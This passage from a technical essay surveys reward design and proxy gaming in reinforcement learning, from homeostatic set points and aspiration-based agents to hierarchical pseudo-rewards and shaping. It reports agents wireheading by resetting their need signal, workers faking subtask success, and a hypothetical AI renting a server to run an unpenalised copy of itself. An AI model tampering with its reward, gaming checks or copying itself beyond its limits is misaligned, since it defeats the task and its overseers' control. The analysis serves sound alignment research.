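Very tasty food causes a milder failure. Keramati and Gutkin model it as a fixed bonus T on top of the fall in drive. If drive is the squared gap between the agent's state and its set point, and each portion contains K units of food, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A bonus of 6 on one-unit portions makes the agent eat as if its set point were 3 units higher. It overeats but still stops, whereas an agent without a set point would keep eating.

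Suppose the agent can also reset the hunger reading itself. If its drive is 10 and food is ten steps away, eating at the tenth step is worth 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.14. Resetting the reading immediately is worth the full 10, so the agent prefers to tamper. With a penalty of 1 for resetting, tampering is worth only 9 and the agent goes for the food. An agent with no set point might instead earn reward for every rise in the reading and be able to raise it by 10 at each step. Tampering would then be worth 1,000, or 900 with a penalty of 1 each time. A set point doesn't prevent tampering, but it limits the reward from it, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter the agent.

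*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an experiment on this problem. The researchers gave agents a satiation signal with a provable cap on its return and trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In both tasks the agents *wireheaded*, meaning they acted on the reward signal instead of the task. They ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, and agents that could fill the signal themselves did worse than agents with no such signal. A modest penalty on the reset restored task performance.

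This result is worse than the arithmetic above would suggest. In the hunger example, tampering was the best policy until it was penalized. In the experiment, solving the task was already the best policy at every setting the researchers checked, yet the agents still learned to game the signal. Capping the reward from gaming doesn't help much if the learner finds gaming first. The evidence comes from only two tasks and one training algorithm, but it is the most direct test of claim 2 so far, and it counts against the claim in its simple form.

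### Several bounded goals

Roland Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that one set point is not enough. Organisms have many needs and must meet all of them, since a double helping of food doesn't make up for having no water. An agent that adds its objectives together can ignore this and push whichever objective is easiest. Pihlakas proposes penalizing the squared distance from each target:

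penalty = w₁(x₁ − x₁*)² + w₂(x₂ − x₂*)² + …,

where the weights w express priorities. Suppose an agent is 4 units short of food and 4 short of water, and can obtain 4 units in all. Spending everything on food leaves a penalty of 0 + 16. Splitting the supply leaves 4 + 4. A plain sum of the shortfalls would be 4 either way, so it gives the agent no reason to balance them.

Pihlakas expects several benefits. Effort spent on one goal becomes harder to justify as the others drift from their targets. An agent that has made its 100 paperclips can stop instead of searching for small improvements. If its design assumes that its targets will change, it should also have less reason to resist a person who changes them.

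A commenter on the post raises what looks like the hardest problem for this view. The commenter describes an AI whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and which incurs a small penalty for every thought and action. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because the penalty would outweigh the tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server and run a copy of its own code without the penalty. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Adding more goals doesn't obviously help, because the original AI can pursue its other goals while the copy builds the fortress.

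Pihlakas replies that bounded goals are necessary for safety but not sufficient, and disputes that making a copy has no downside for the original agent, because that agent remains responsible for whatever the copy does. A properly built copy would also have the same range of goals and would treat wall-building as having diminishing returns. Pihlakas adds that a request for 100 paperclips usually means making them, not keeping 100 in a bin forever, since someone will presumably collect them.

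The point about copies assumes that the agent builds its copies properly, which the commenter doubts. The point about the request is stronger, because if the goal is complete on delivery, the agent has nothing left to guard. But that protection comes from how someone words the goal, not from the set point.

Squaring the penalty also makes the fortress more attractive. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a thief takes all 100 paperclips. The expected penalty is 0.0001 × 100² = 1, the same as being one paperclip short for certain. With an unsquared penalty, it would be 0.01. Squaring helps balance several needs, but it also makes an agent willing to devote a hundred times as many resources to preventing this unlikely loss. Keramati and Gutkin count the same aversion to risk among the strengths of their model, and it is a strength for an animal. A designer who uses squared penalties should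 also decide how much certainty is enough.

Another commenter considers bounded goals a great design for agents of roughly human ability and speed that can't make large numbers of copies of themselves. Those limits seem right, because the argument depends on extra effort being hard to supply, and copying can make it easy.

### Language models with targets

An agent that is given a target may not hold it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model ran ten episodes of 100 steps per task. At every step it received the current numbers, its reward and the full history, and replied with how much to consume or harvest.

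Both models mostly succeeded when they had one internal quantity to keep near its target. Both showed runaway behavior when they had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one episode, GPT-4o-mini managed well for about 40 steps, then began overconsuming one resource and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it increased its consumption at almost every step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and one quantity was 10,984 units over its target while the other stayed within a few units of its own.

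Another task had no targets, but each extra unit of a resource earned less than the one before, so the best policy was to split the ten units available at each step between two resources. In one episode, Claude 3.5 Haiku started evenly, then put all ten units into the same resource for the last 90 steps, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. Hinting in the instructions that balance was beneficial improved performance but didn't eliminate the failures. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that a model usually doesn't recover once it has made this kind of switch.

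Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that this is not specification gaming. The models lost reward by overconsuming, so they weren't exploiting a flaw in the proxy. The researchers present annotated excerpts from individual episodes, which show that the failures happen, but they don't report how often each one occurred.

One of their explanations is that the models fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain, and another is that they copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The most extreme episode fits the second better. Consumption rose from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and 35, and was still rising by fives when it passed 300. A model that continues number patterns would produce that sequence without pursuing any quantity. Whatever the cause, putting a target in the instructions did not give the model a control loop, since a simple controller that replaces any shortfall and otherwise waits would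 never have ordered 325 units.

Both models are now far behind the best available, and Three Laws, Pihlakas's research group, had listed no posts by July 2026 that repeat these tests on newer models. The nearest recent evidence concerns a different kind of task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most leading models keep to their assigned goal under adversarial pressure, but that many drift after reading a history in which a weaker agent has drifted. A planner that reads a cheaper executor's transcripts may therefore continue the executor's mistakes instead of correcting them.

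### Asking for an amount

Another approach builds the target into the decision procedure. The SatisfIA project, led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, develops *aspiration-based agents*. The user gives such an agent a range of acceptable outcomes, called an aspiration. The agent then looks for a policy whose expected result falls in that range, without maximizing anything.

The basic algorithm works backward through a model of the environment to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals reachable from each state. It then works forward. At each state the agent chooses an action, at random if necessary, so that the expected total stays in range, and passes an achievable aspiration on to the next state. If one machine makes 60 paperclips on average and another makes 140, an agent can meet an aspiration of 100 by tossing a coin to pick between them.

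In 2024 Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver proved that a version of this algorithm works for several measures at once. If the aspiration is achievable, the policy meets it in expectation, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions. Many policies usually meet the same aspiration, so the designer can choose one that favors cautious actions.

Keeping an expected value within a range addresses the fortress problem better than a squared penalty does. An agent that must keep the expected number of paperclips between 95 and 105 gains nothing by raising its certainty from 99.99% to 99.9999%, because both satisfy the aspiration, so it has no incentive to build the fortress or the tireless copy. But the aspiration doesn't forbid either one, since a policy that includes a fortress may also land in the range. Safety therefore depends heavily on the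 rules for choosing among acceptable policies. Those rules also have to exclude gambles such as a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 paperclips and otherwise none, which is within the range because its expected value is 100.

The proof covers finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and it assumes the agent has a model of the environment. It concerns the measures the user supplies, so a policy that fakes a measure can satisfy the aspiration just as well as one that doesn't.

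Learning agents can do something similar in a larger environment. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a running total of the reward it has collected, called its *stock*. To ask for a return of 5, you can start the stock at −5 and train the agent to bring the total to zero. In Pong, a single trained agent could reach various specific scores on request. An agent like this would be ideal for testing claim 2, because the tester could hold the proxy at several levels and measure the true return at each. Pong alone can't provide that test, because its score isn't a proxy for another goal.

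### Klopf's objection

A. Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, argued in a 1972 report and in his 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron* that homeostasis, or keeping conditions near a target, is too limited a principle to explain intelligence. He proposed that living systems instead seek a maximal condition, which he called *heterostasis*, and that even single neurons do this by seeking excitation and avoiding inhibition. On this view, keeping the body stable is a means of reaching the maximal condition. Klopf's ideas influenced Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, and through them helped start modern reinforcement learning.

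Keramati and Gutkin's model weakens part of this objection. Their agents prepare for future needs and can learn to value things that merely predict food, which older theories of drive had trouble explaining. An agent can therefore learn complicated behavior to maintain a fixed set point. But Keramati and Gutkin concede that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, and that novelty and social rewards remain a challenge. Pihlakas accepts that many performance goals have no natural upper limit and proposes diminishing returns for those.

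Klopf's point matters in practice because a designer has to choose the target. There is an obvious right temperature for a room, but no obvious right amount of scientific discovery or profit. If the target x* is so high that the agent can never reach it, minimizing the gap x* − x is the same as maximizing x, which defeats the purpose of setting a target. This is why the sales agent with an unreachable quota was under the same pressure as a maximizer.

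### Set points without layers

Very little of this depends on layers. Keramati and Gutkin's agent has one policy and one reward, so it is a flat learner with set points. The Pong agent is flat too. If a layered agent with targets resists gaming better than a flat maximizer, the targets may explain the whole difference. A fair comparison would give the flat agent the same set points.

Layers don't guarantee bounded behavior either. Suppose a worker makes exactly as many sales calls as its manager asks for and then stops. The manager's reward is total sales, so it raises the daily quota by 10% a week. A quota of 100 calls grows to more than 14,000 in a year. Although the worker only meets a target each day, the agent as a whole is maximizing sales. A reviewer who finds set points at the lower levels therefore has to check what changes them, up to the top-level goal.

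A hierarchy can add the ability to change a set point that turns out to be wrong, as the upper loop did in the room with two thermometers. That benefit does come from the layers, but it requires an upper level with its own accurate reading and a reachable target.

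## Setting rewards for the lower levels

Even with a good sensor and a sensible target, a manager still has to get the worker to pursue that target. In a learning agent, this means giving the worker a pseudo-reward, and every pseudo-reward is a new proxy. For example, the manager may send the worker to a doorway because it leads to the goal, but the worker is rewarded just for being in the doorway. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried several ways of designing these rewards, which differ mainly in how much of the original task's reward reaches the worker.

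### Paying workers to obey

The simplest method rewards a lower level only for obeying the level above it. Dayan and Hinton proposed it in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992) and tested it on a maze. They divide the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, and give every region a manager. A manager can order the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current region.

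Dayan and Hinton call their first principle *reward hiding*. A manager rewards the level below for carrying out its command, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. A worker that obeys a mistaken command still earns its reward, while one that disobeys earns nothing, even if it happens to satisfy the manager's own goal.

Reward hiding lets workers become good at moving around before any level has found the goal. It is also the mechanism behind claim 3, because a worker that earns nothing for coins has no reason to stay beside one. The risk is that the worker is rewarded only for passing the manager's test of success, so nothing in its reward discourages it from passing that test without doing the job.

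The manager may eventually issue a command less often if the worker keeps faking the job. Each manager is rewarded for satisfying the one above it, so a command that repeatedly fails to help with that loses value in the manager's estimates. This is a mild form of the correction in claim 1, but it doesn't correct the worker's behavior, and it happens only if the faked job lowers the manager's own reward.

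Under the second principle, *information hiding*, a worker doesn't know what task its manager has received, and the manager doesn't know how the worker carried out a command, only whether the result met the stated condition and roughly how much effort it took. Each level then has far fewer situations to learn about, but a worker can't tell when an order has stopped making sense. Dayan and Hinton concede that a worker that knew the task two levels up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. For proxy gaming, hiding the worker's methods from its manager is the bigger problem, because those methods are often what would reveal a faked job.

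In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal agent with ordinary Q-learning, a flat method that estimates the return from each action in each state. The feudal agent was slower at first, because many of its moves did not carry out any command, but later learned much faster. The same thing happened after they moved the goal. They hardly tuned either method and advise caution in interpreting the results. The trained agent also made some poor moves because of how the regions divided the maze, such as going north beside a barrier where south was better. Dayan and Hinton worry more that the coarse view at the upper levels can leave out details that determine what happens next, which can make a task impossible to solve.

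None of this tested whether workers cheat. A worker in this maze could only satisfy "go south" by going south.

### Options

Most tasks do not divide into regions as neatly as a maze does. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes reusable behaviour more generally, using what it calls *options*. An option has a policy, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and a set of states in which the agent may start it. In the paper's example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option ends when the door is open, and the agent may start it only where there is a door.

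An option doesn't need a pseudo-reward, because an engineer can write its whole policy by hand, for instance to dock a robot with its charger. A fixed policy can't learn to game anything, but a wrong termination condition can still mislead the manager. If a door-opening option ends when the knob turns instead of when the door opens, the manager will carry on as though the door were open.

Training an option introduces a proxy. Sutton and colleagues suggest giving each possible stopping state a *subgoal value* and training the option to maximize the ordinary reward it collects on the way plus the value of the state where it stops. Someone has to choose those values, which is harder than it looks.

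### The wrong door

In Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method, first published in 1998, the designer defines the subtasks and the agent learns how to carry them out. His *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* illustrates the method with a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The job is split into getting the passenger and delivering the passenger, and both parts use a subtask for driving to a given place. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends, a list of permitted actions, and a pseudo-reward for each way of ending. While a subtask runs, the agent also receives the original reward.

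Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy. A *hierarchically optimal* policy collects the most reward of any policy that the hierarchy allows. In a *recursively optimal* policy, each subtask is optimal for that subtask alone, given how the subtasks below it behave. MAXQ guarantees recursive optimality, which is the weaker standard.

Suppose a worker has to leave a room with two doors, and each step gives a reward of -1. The near door is 3 steps away, but the goal is 12 steps beyond it. The far door is 5 steps away, and the goal is 4 steps beyond it. If the worker's subtask ends at the door and neither door has a pseudo-reward, the worker takes the near door.

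| Door | Steps to the door | Steps left | Whole task | Worker's reward, doors unpriced | Worker's reward, doors priced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 12 | 15 | −3 | −15 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 | −5 | −9 |

The agent takes 15 steps instead of 9, although each part does its own job perfectly, because the worker's reward counts only the steps up to the door. Switching from the far door to the near one raises the worker's reward and lowers the reward for the whole task, so the worker's reward is hackable in the sense that Skalse and colleagues define.

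The last column shows the fix. If the designer gives each door a pseudo-reward equal to minus the number of steps remaining, the worker compares −15 with −9 and takes the far door. In Dietterich's own two-room maze, the correct pseudo-rewards are −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. With these values set correctly, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal.

The penalties for using each door don't always have to be exact, but how accurate they must be depends on where the worker starts. The worker chooses correctly from the square in the example if the near door's penalty is at least 3 higher than the far door's. But a worker that starts 1 step from the near door and 7 from the far one needs a gap of more than 6 (the true gap is 8). A designer who tests only from the first square and sets the gap at 5 will see the worker choose correctly there and miss the error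 elsewhere.

The rewards for each door also go out of date. If someone blocks the corridor beyond the far door and adds 10 steps to that route, the worker will still go that way and take 19 steps, when the near door would take 15. Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because it lets the agent learn a subtask once, without regard to context, and reuse it. A worker with these rewards loses that independence, because the rewards depend on where the agent is going next.

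Dietterich credits Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin with a method that sets the pseudo-rewards automatically. It guesses them, solves the subtasks, calculates the value of each terminal state from the solutions, and repeats. The process converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole hierarchy many times and isn't always faster than solving the flat problem. In practice, Dietterich used a cruder scheme that gives a pseudo-reward of 0 for ending in any goal state and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else. This pushes the lower level to reach a goal state but doesn't help it choose among them.

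Hierarchical optimality is still measured by the reward the designer wrote. Dietterich notes that an agent that chooses among fixed options reaches hierarchical optimality, and that if it can also choose single-step actions, it converges to the best policy overall. A perfect flat learner would find the same policy, so a layered agent with single-step actions would game the reward in the same ways.

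### Two workers that never finish

Dietterich reports that it is easy to make mistakes when defining a subtask's goal. In an example from the same maze, the left room's worker succeeds when the robot leaves that room. A natural mistake is to define the right room's subtask in nearly the same way, so that its worker succeeds when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room.

From most squares in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the second worker takes the robot back into the left room. The first worker then takes it out again, and the cycle repeats forever. Both workers succeed every time, so a log of their subtasks would contain no failures.

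A higher level that was penalized for each step would detect the problem but couldn't fix it, because it can choose only between the two subtasks that make up the loop. The designer has to fix it by counting the second subtask as a success only when the robot reaches the goal. Better sensors wouldn't remove this limit on claim 1, because a higher level that detects a failure also needs another subtask to choose.

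### Keeping pseudo-reward out of the manager's accounts

A manager chooses between subtasks by estimating the value of each. If those estimates include the pseudo-rewards it gives the lower levels, the manager can end up choosing subtasks for their pseudo-rewards rather than for their contribution to the overall task.

Suppose the manager in the two-door room can order the worker to use a particular door. The worker is slow to learn to reach the near door, so the designer gives it a pseudo-reward of 10 for getting there. The true reward is -15 for the near route and -9 for the far route. If the manager's reward also includes the 10, the near route appears to be worth -5, and the manager starts ordering the worse route even though its goal hasn't changed and the worker is behaving as it should.

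MAXQ avoids this by having each subtask learn two sets of values. The worker chooses its actions using the first set, which includes the pseudo-reward. The manager receives the second set, which counts only the original reward that the worker's behaviour earns. In Dietterich's words, pseudo-rewards would otherwise "contaminate" the values throughout the hierarchy, and the agent would be solving a different problem from the one it was given.

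Whether the manager's values include a worker's pseudo-reward is one of the easier things to check in a layered design, because it can be seen in the code that computes those values. If the pseudo-reward is left out, a worker can't raise the value its manager assigns to it merely by collecting that bonus, though it can still do so by gaming the original reward, which is passed up to the manager.

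A hierarchy can also settle into stable behaviour that serves no one's goal. Dietterich criticized feudal Q-learning for not converging to any well-defined optimal policy. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a later proof by Diogo Carvalho, Francisco Melo and Pedro Santos that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy. That solution is correct for the rewards each level receives, so a worker given a bad pseudo-reward can converge to exploiting it perfectly.

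### Subtasks that respect the original reward

A feudal worker pursues its subgoal without regard to the reward lost on the way. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem in a grid with two rooms. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Between the start and the hallway lies a field where each step carries a penalty of 1. The best route goes around the field and reaches the goal on the 18th step, for a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. A worker whose subgoal is to reach the hallway by the shortest path goes straight through the field, where the penalty for a single step is larger than the best return for the whole task.

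Their alternative is a *reward-respecting subtask*. If the option stops after K steps in state S, its worker tries to maximize

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1)·R_K + γ^(K−1)·z(S),

where the R terms are the original rewards along the way and z(S) is the value of stopping in S. That stopping value is

z(S) = v(S) + (b − w)·x(S).

Here v(S) is the agent's current estimate of what S is worth on the main task, and x(S) measures how far S has some feature the subtask is meant to attain. In this example, x(S) is 1 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere. The weight w is what that feature currently adds to the estimate, and the bonus weight b is a more optimistic figure. The second term, the *stopping bonus*, gives the worker a reason to stop in the hallway in particular.

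The main change from MAXQ is that the agent's own estimates help set the values of the stopping states, so the designer doesn't have to guess every value. The bonus is still necessary. If z were simply the estimated value, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and Sutton and colleagues point out that solving it would probably add nothing new.

With a bonus weight of 1, the worker learned to go around the field. The researchers then gave a planner accurate models of the available moves and options. Compared with using single steps alone, adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster, while adding the shortest-path option made it slower. The planner still found the best policy in every case.

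The size of the bonus affects which path the worker takes. Sutton and colleagues also tried weights of 0.1, 10 and 100, and at 100 the worker went back to taking the shortest path through the field. When stopping is worth 100 and γ is 0.99, each step of delay reduces the worker's return by about 1, as much as a step through the field does. When stopping is worth 1, a step of delay reduces it by only about 0.01, so a detour loses little. A subtask's formula can therefore include the original reward without that reward affecting the worker's behavior in practice, so a reviewer has to compare the numbers as well as read the formula.

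The larger test had four rooms. Each action moved the agent in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in each of the other directions one-ninth of the time. The test compared reward-respecting options, one for each of the four hallways, with three other kinds. Shortest-path options left out the original reward, as before. *Eigenoptions* used signals derived from the layout of the rooms. The *option-critic* method learned options from the main reward alone, without separate subtasks.

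Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. Planning with single steps started slowly but finished slightly ahead of the rest, though Sutton and colleagues say the difference may not be significant. They measured performance by the planner's own estimate of the starting state's value, which for many of the methods slightly exceeded the highest possible value. They therefore reran the comparisons using the returns that the resulting policies actually earned.

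The option-critic result is more surprising, since those options also earned the original reward. They rarely became four distinct and useful skills, and some behaved almost at random in much of the grid. Sutton and colleagues attribute this partly to the method learning only about the states its options tend to visit, and partly to it having no stopping values of its own to distinguish one option from another. So a useful subtask apparently needs its own reward, which would be a proxy.

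These experiments support using reward-respecting subtasks to plan efficiently. They provide little evidence about gaming. The original reward in both grids exactly matched what the researchers wanted, so passing more of it to the worker could hardly do harm.

### Hints that cancel out

Designers of flat learners often add extra rewards as hints, a practice called *shaping*. One form of shaping, developed for these learners, rewards intermediate progress without changing which policies are best.

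Badly chosen rewards meant as hints are a well-known cause of proxy gaming. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen's simplified version has a row of positions where each step gives a reward of −1. If a step toward the goal adds 3, a step forward gives a total of 2 and a step back gives −1, so the rider gains 1 on every round trip and can repeat it indefinitely.

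Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of hint that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential in the bicycle example rises by 3 with each position and there is no discounting, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4. A round trip therefore earns −2, which is its true reward. The part of Keramati and Gutkin's drive reward that cancelled from step to step is also a potential-based hint, with Φ = −D.

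Over a whole task, the hints add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, so they shift every policy's return by the same amount and can't change the ranking. Ng and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal with the hints if and only if it is optimal without them, and that any other form of hint can lead to worse behaviour unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* later showed that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based hints have the same effect as starting the learner with different initial estimates, which can speed up learning without changing the goal.

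The guarantee doesn't carry over to a worker whose subtask ends partway through. The hints cancel only if the learner continues to the end of the task, where the potential is zero. A worker that stops at a door after K steps collects γ^K·Φ(door) − Φ(start), which favors the door with the higher potential. Potentials of −12 for the near door and −4 for the far one are the same values as in the earlier table. If the designer swaps them by mistake, a flat learner that continues to the goal can still learn the 9-step route, but the worker will keep choosing the wrong door however long it trains.

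### Subgoals as advice

*Goal-space planning* keeps the guarantee by using subgoals without requiring a worker to pursue them. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024), the agent is given a few subgoals, such as the hallways between rooms. It learns roughly how much reward it will collect between neighbouring subgoals and how long the trip takes. It then plans over the subgoals to find the value of each one, and uses those values to estimate the value of ordinary states nearby. That estimate becomes the potential Φ for a flat learner.

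The method sped up learning in a four-room grid and in two games where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. Lo and colleagues also tried using the subgoal values directly as learning targets instead of as hints. That agent learned much more slowly or settled on a worse policy, which is some evidence that subgoal values work better as hints.

Badly placed subgoals can still make an agent settle on a worse route. Lo and colleagues used a grid with two routes to the goal, one slightly shorter than the other. When they placed subgoals only along the longer route, the map wrongly showed that route as the only one, and the agent learned it and stayed with it. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Ng and colleagues, because the shorter route was still the best policy under the shaped reward, but the agent didn't explore enough to find it.

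The same placement became an advantage later, when the researchers put a pool of lava on the shorter route. Agents with subgoals along the longer route, or along both routes, switched to the longer route fastest, while agents with no subgoals near either route changed the least. So whether a set of subgoals is good depends on the task, and can change as soon as the task does.

Poor models cause similar problems. In the harder ball game, an agent whose subgoal models were trained for only two passes settled on a poor policy. With four passes, it reached the goal about ten times as quickly. As in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, knowing the best policy isn't enough to predict which policy a learner will find.

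A small engineering fix can also cancel the guarantee. With a neural network as the learner, the hints were sometimes ten times larger than the ordinary reward, and the agent converged to a worse policy. Lo and colleagues tried multiplying the hints by 0.1, and separately tried *clipping* them, or cutting off any value above 1 or below −1. Both worked in their test. Multiplying is safe in theory because a tenth of a potential is still a potential, but clipping is not, as they acknowledge. Suppose the potential rises by 1 on each of five steps and then falls by 5 on a single step back to the start. Without clipping, the hints add up to zero over the loop. With clipping, the agent gains 5 on the way up and loses only 1 on the way down, so it can again earn reward by going in circles, at 4 per lap.

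### Inheriting the reward's faults

Hints added through potential-based shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged even when that policy is bad, so they don't introduce a new proxy, but they can't repair an existing one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the work of Ng and colleagues by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies. If circling the lagoon is optimal under the CoastRunners score, it stays optimal after any of these changes.

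Reward-respecting subtasks have the same weakness. The coin in the first two-room task is worth about 2 to an agent that never leaves. In a small grid where each square has its own feature, stopping in the doorway is worth exactly the bonus weight. If that weight is 1, the worker does better by staying with the coin, so its option never stops and the manager never gets to choose again. A feudal worker with the same subgoal would walk past the coin.

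The designer can get the reward-respecting worker out of the trap by raising the bonus. A weight of 3 would be enough here if the doorway is close, and the worker would still go around a field of penalties. But the bonus has to exceed the value of staying in the trap, and the designer may not know that a trap exists. If the coin gave a hundred times as much reward, the bonus would have to be above 200, and the worker would then go straight through the field, as it did when the weight was 100. A time limit on the option would at least return control to the manager, though the manager may send the worker back if the coin counts toward its own reward.

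| What the lower level learns from | At the coin | At the field of penalties | What can go wrong in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience only (feudal) | Walks past | Walks through | The worker fakes the result |
| Original reward plus set prices for endings (MAXQ) | Stays, unless leaving pays more | Goes around, unless haste pays more | Wrong or outdated prices, endless loops |
| Original reward plus a stopping bonus (reward-respecting) | Stays, unless the bonus is large | Goes around, unless the bonus is very large | A badly sized bonus |
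| Original reward plus potential-based hints, with no worker | Stays | Goes around | Bad advice that the learner never overcomes |

The more of the original reward a subtask includes, the more of that reward's faults it inherits. The feudal worker isn't drawn to the coin, but it tramples the field, both because it receives none of the original reward. This weakens claim 3. An intermediate goal can keep an agent out of a reward trap only if the worker doesn't receive the reward that makes the trap attractive, and that reward may also be the worker's only signal that it is causing damage along the way.

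The choice of reward for the lower level may not matter much when the original reward has no trap in it. Dayan and Hinton mention two systems that J. W. Jameson built to balance a pole. In one, the lower level earned reward for following the upper level's commands. In the other, both levels received the same reward from the world. Both systems kept the pole up for long periods.

One compromise is to pass penalties down to the worker but withhold positive rewards. In the two-room grid, a worker trained this way would go around the field and walk past the coin. The compromise would work wherever the designer can tell in advance which rewards warn the worker of real hazards and which would distract it from its task. But a designer who knew which rewards were distracting could usually have left them out of the original reward. The designers of the boat race didn't know which of their rewards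 would be distracting.

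## Training the levels together

A pseudo-reward determines what a worker should eventually learn, but the manager can only use what the worker can already do. In the best-known layered agents since 2017, manager and worker are neural networks that start with random behaviour and learn at the same time. Suppose the manager sets a four-legged robot the goal of moving 5 metres east. Early in training the robot falls over, so the manager learns to rate that goal poorly. Later the worker can reach it easily, but the manager's stored experience still includes the early failures, which keep the rating too low. The worker has a similar problem, because it practises the goals the manager currently prefers and may be given different ones later.

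When two levels train together, each is part of the other's environment, so each learns in an environment that keeps changing. This is called *non-stationarity*. Some of the resulting failures are proxy gaming, and others are only unstable learning. A reviewer needs to tell them apart because a fix for one can hide the other.

### Three ways to train both levels

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) applied Dayan and Hinton's feudal scheme to deep neural networks. The manager builds an internal description of the game and outputs a direction for changing that description over the next ten steps. The worker's pseudo-reward is the average cosine of the angle between this direction and the actual change. The cosine is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The researchers chose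 directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary state. The cosine ignores distance, so a tiny change in the right direction earns as much as a large one.

The worker also receives the game's reward, which Dayan and Hinton would have hidden from it. The manager learns only from the game's reward, and no training signal passes between the two networks. If one did, Vezhnevets and colleagues point out, the manager's goals would lose their meaning and become ordinary internal signals. Nobody could check whether the worker had met a goal. On Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the system did much better than a flat network with memory.

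HIRO, which Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a year later, drops the learned description. Its manager asks for a change in the robot's observed position and posture, and the worker's reward is minus the distance still to go:

reward = −‖s + g − s′‖,

where s is the state before the step, g is the requested change and s′ is the state after the step. If the worker has to move 5 metres and covers 3, its reward is −2. It gets useful feedback from the first step, even if the agent has never completed the task.

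The researchers tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. After 10 million steps, its success rate was 99% at walking through a maze, 92% at pushing a block out of the way and 66% at pushing a block into a chasm to cross it. A flat agent made almost no progress. A version with the main features of FeUdal Networks scored zero on all three tasks, though the researchers had to rebuild those features in their own code.

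Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), by contrast, used no pseudo-reward in *The Option-Critic Architecture*. The agent learns each option's actions and stopping rule from the task reward. If continuing the current option from a given state is worth less than the average value of choosing again, training makes the option more likely to stop there.

In a grid with four rooms, the options learned to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent doorways were useful. When the researchers moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than two flat learners. The options learn directly from the task reward, so they have no pseudo-reward to game, but any fault in the task reward affects them too.

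### What to look for in the logs

| Failure | What the logs contain | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable subgoals | The worker ends each subtask about as far from its subgoal as it began | Unstable learning |
| Trivial subgoals | The worker meets almost every subgoal, but the task return stays flat | Proxy gaming by the manager |
| Loose thresholds | The worker stops at the edge of the accepted zone, and the next subtask often fails | Proxy gaming by the worker |
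| Collapsed options | Options last one step, or one option runs for the whole episode | Loss of the hierarchy |
| Stale data | The manager's value for an order disagrees with recent results | Unstable learning |

Most training dashboards plot the task return and the share of subgoals met. Those two curves can reveal trivial subgoals, but detecting the other failures requires more detailed records.

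### Subgoals that are too hard or too easy

A manager that ignores its worker's limits can keep asking for places the worker can't reach. The worker then fails repeatedly and learns little, and the manager learns little from those failures. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, measure the problem with a ratio that is easy to log:

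R = distance to the subgoal at the end / distance to the subgoal at the start.

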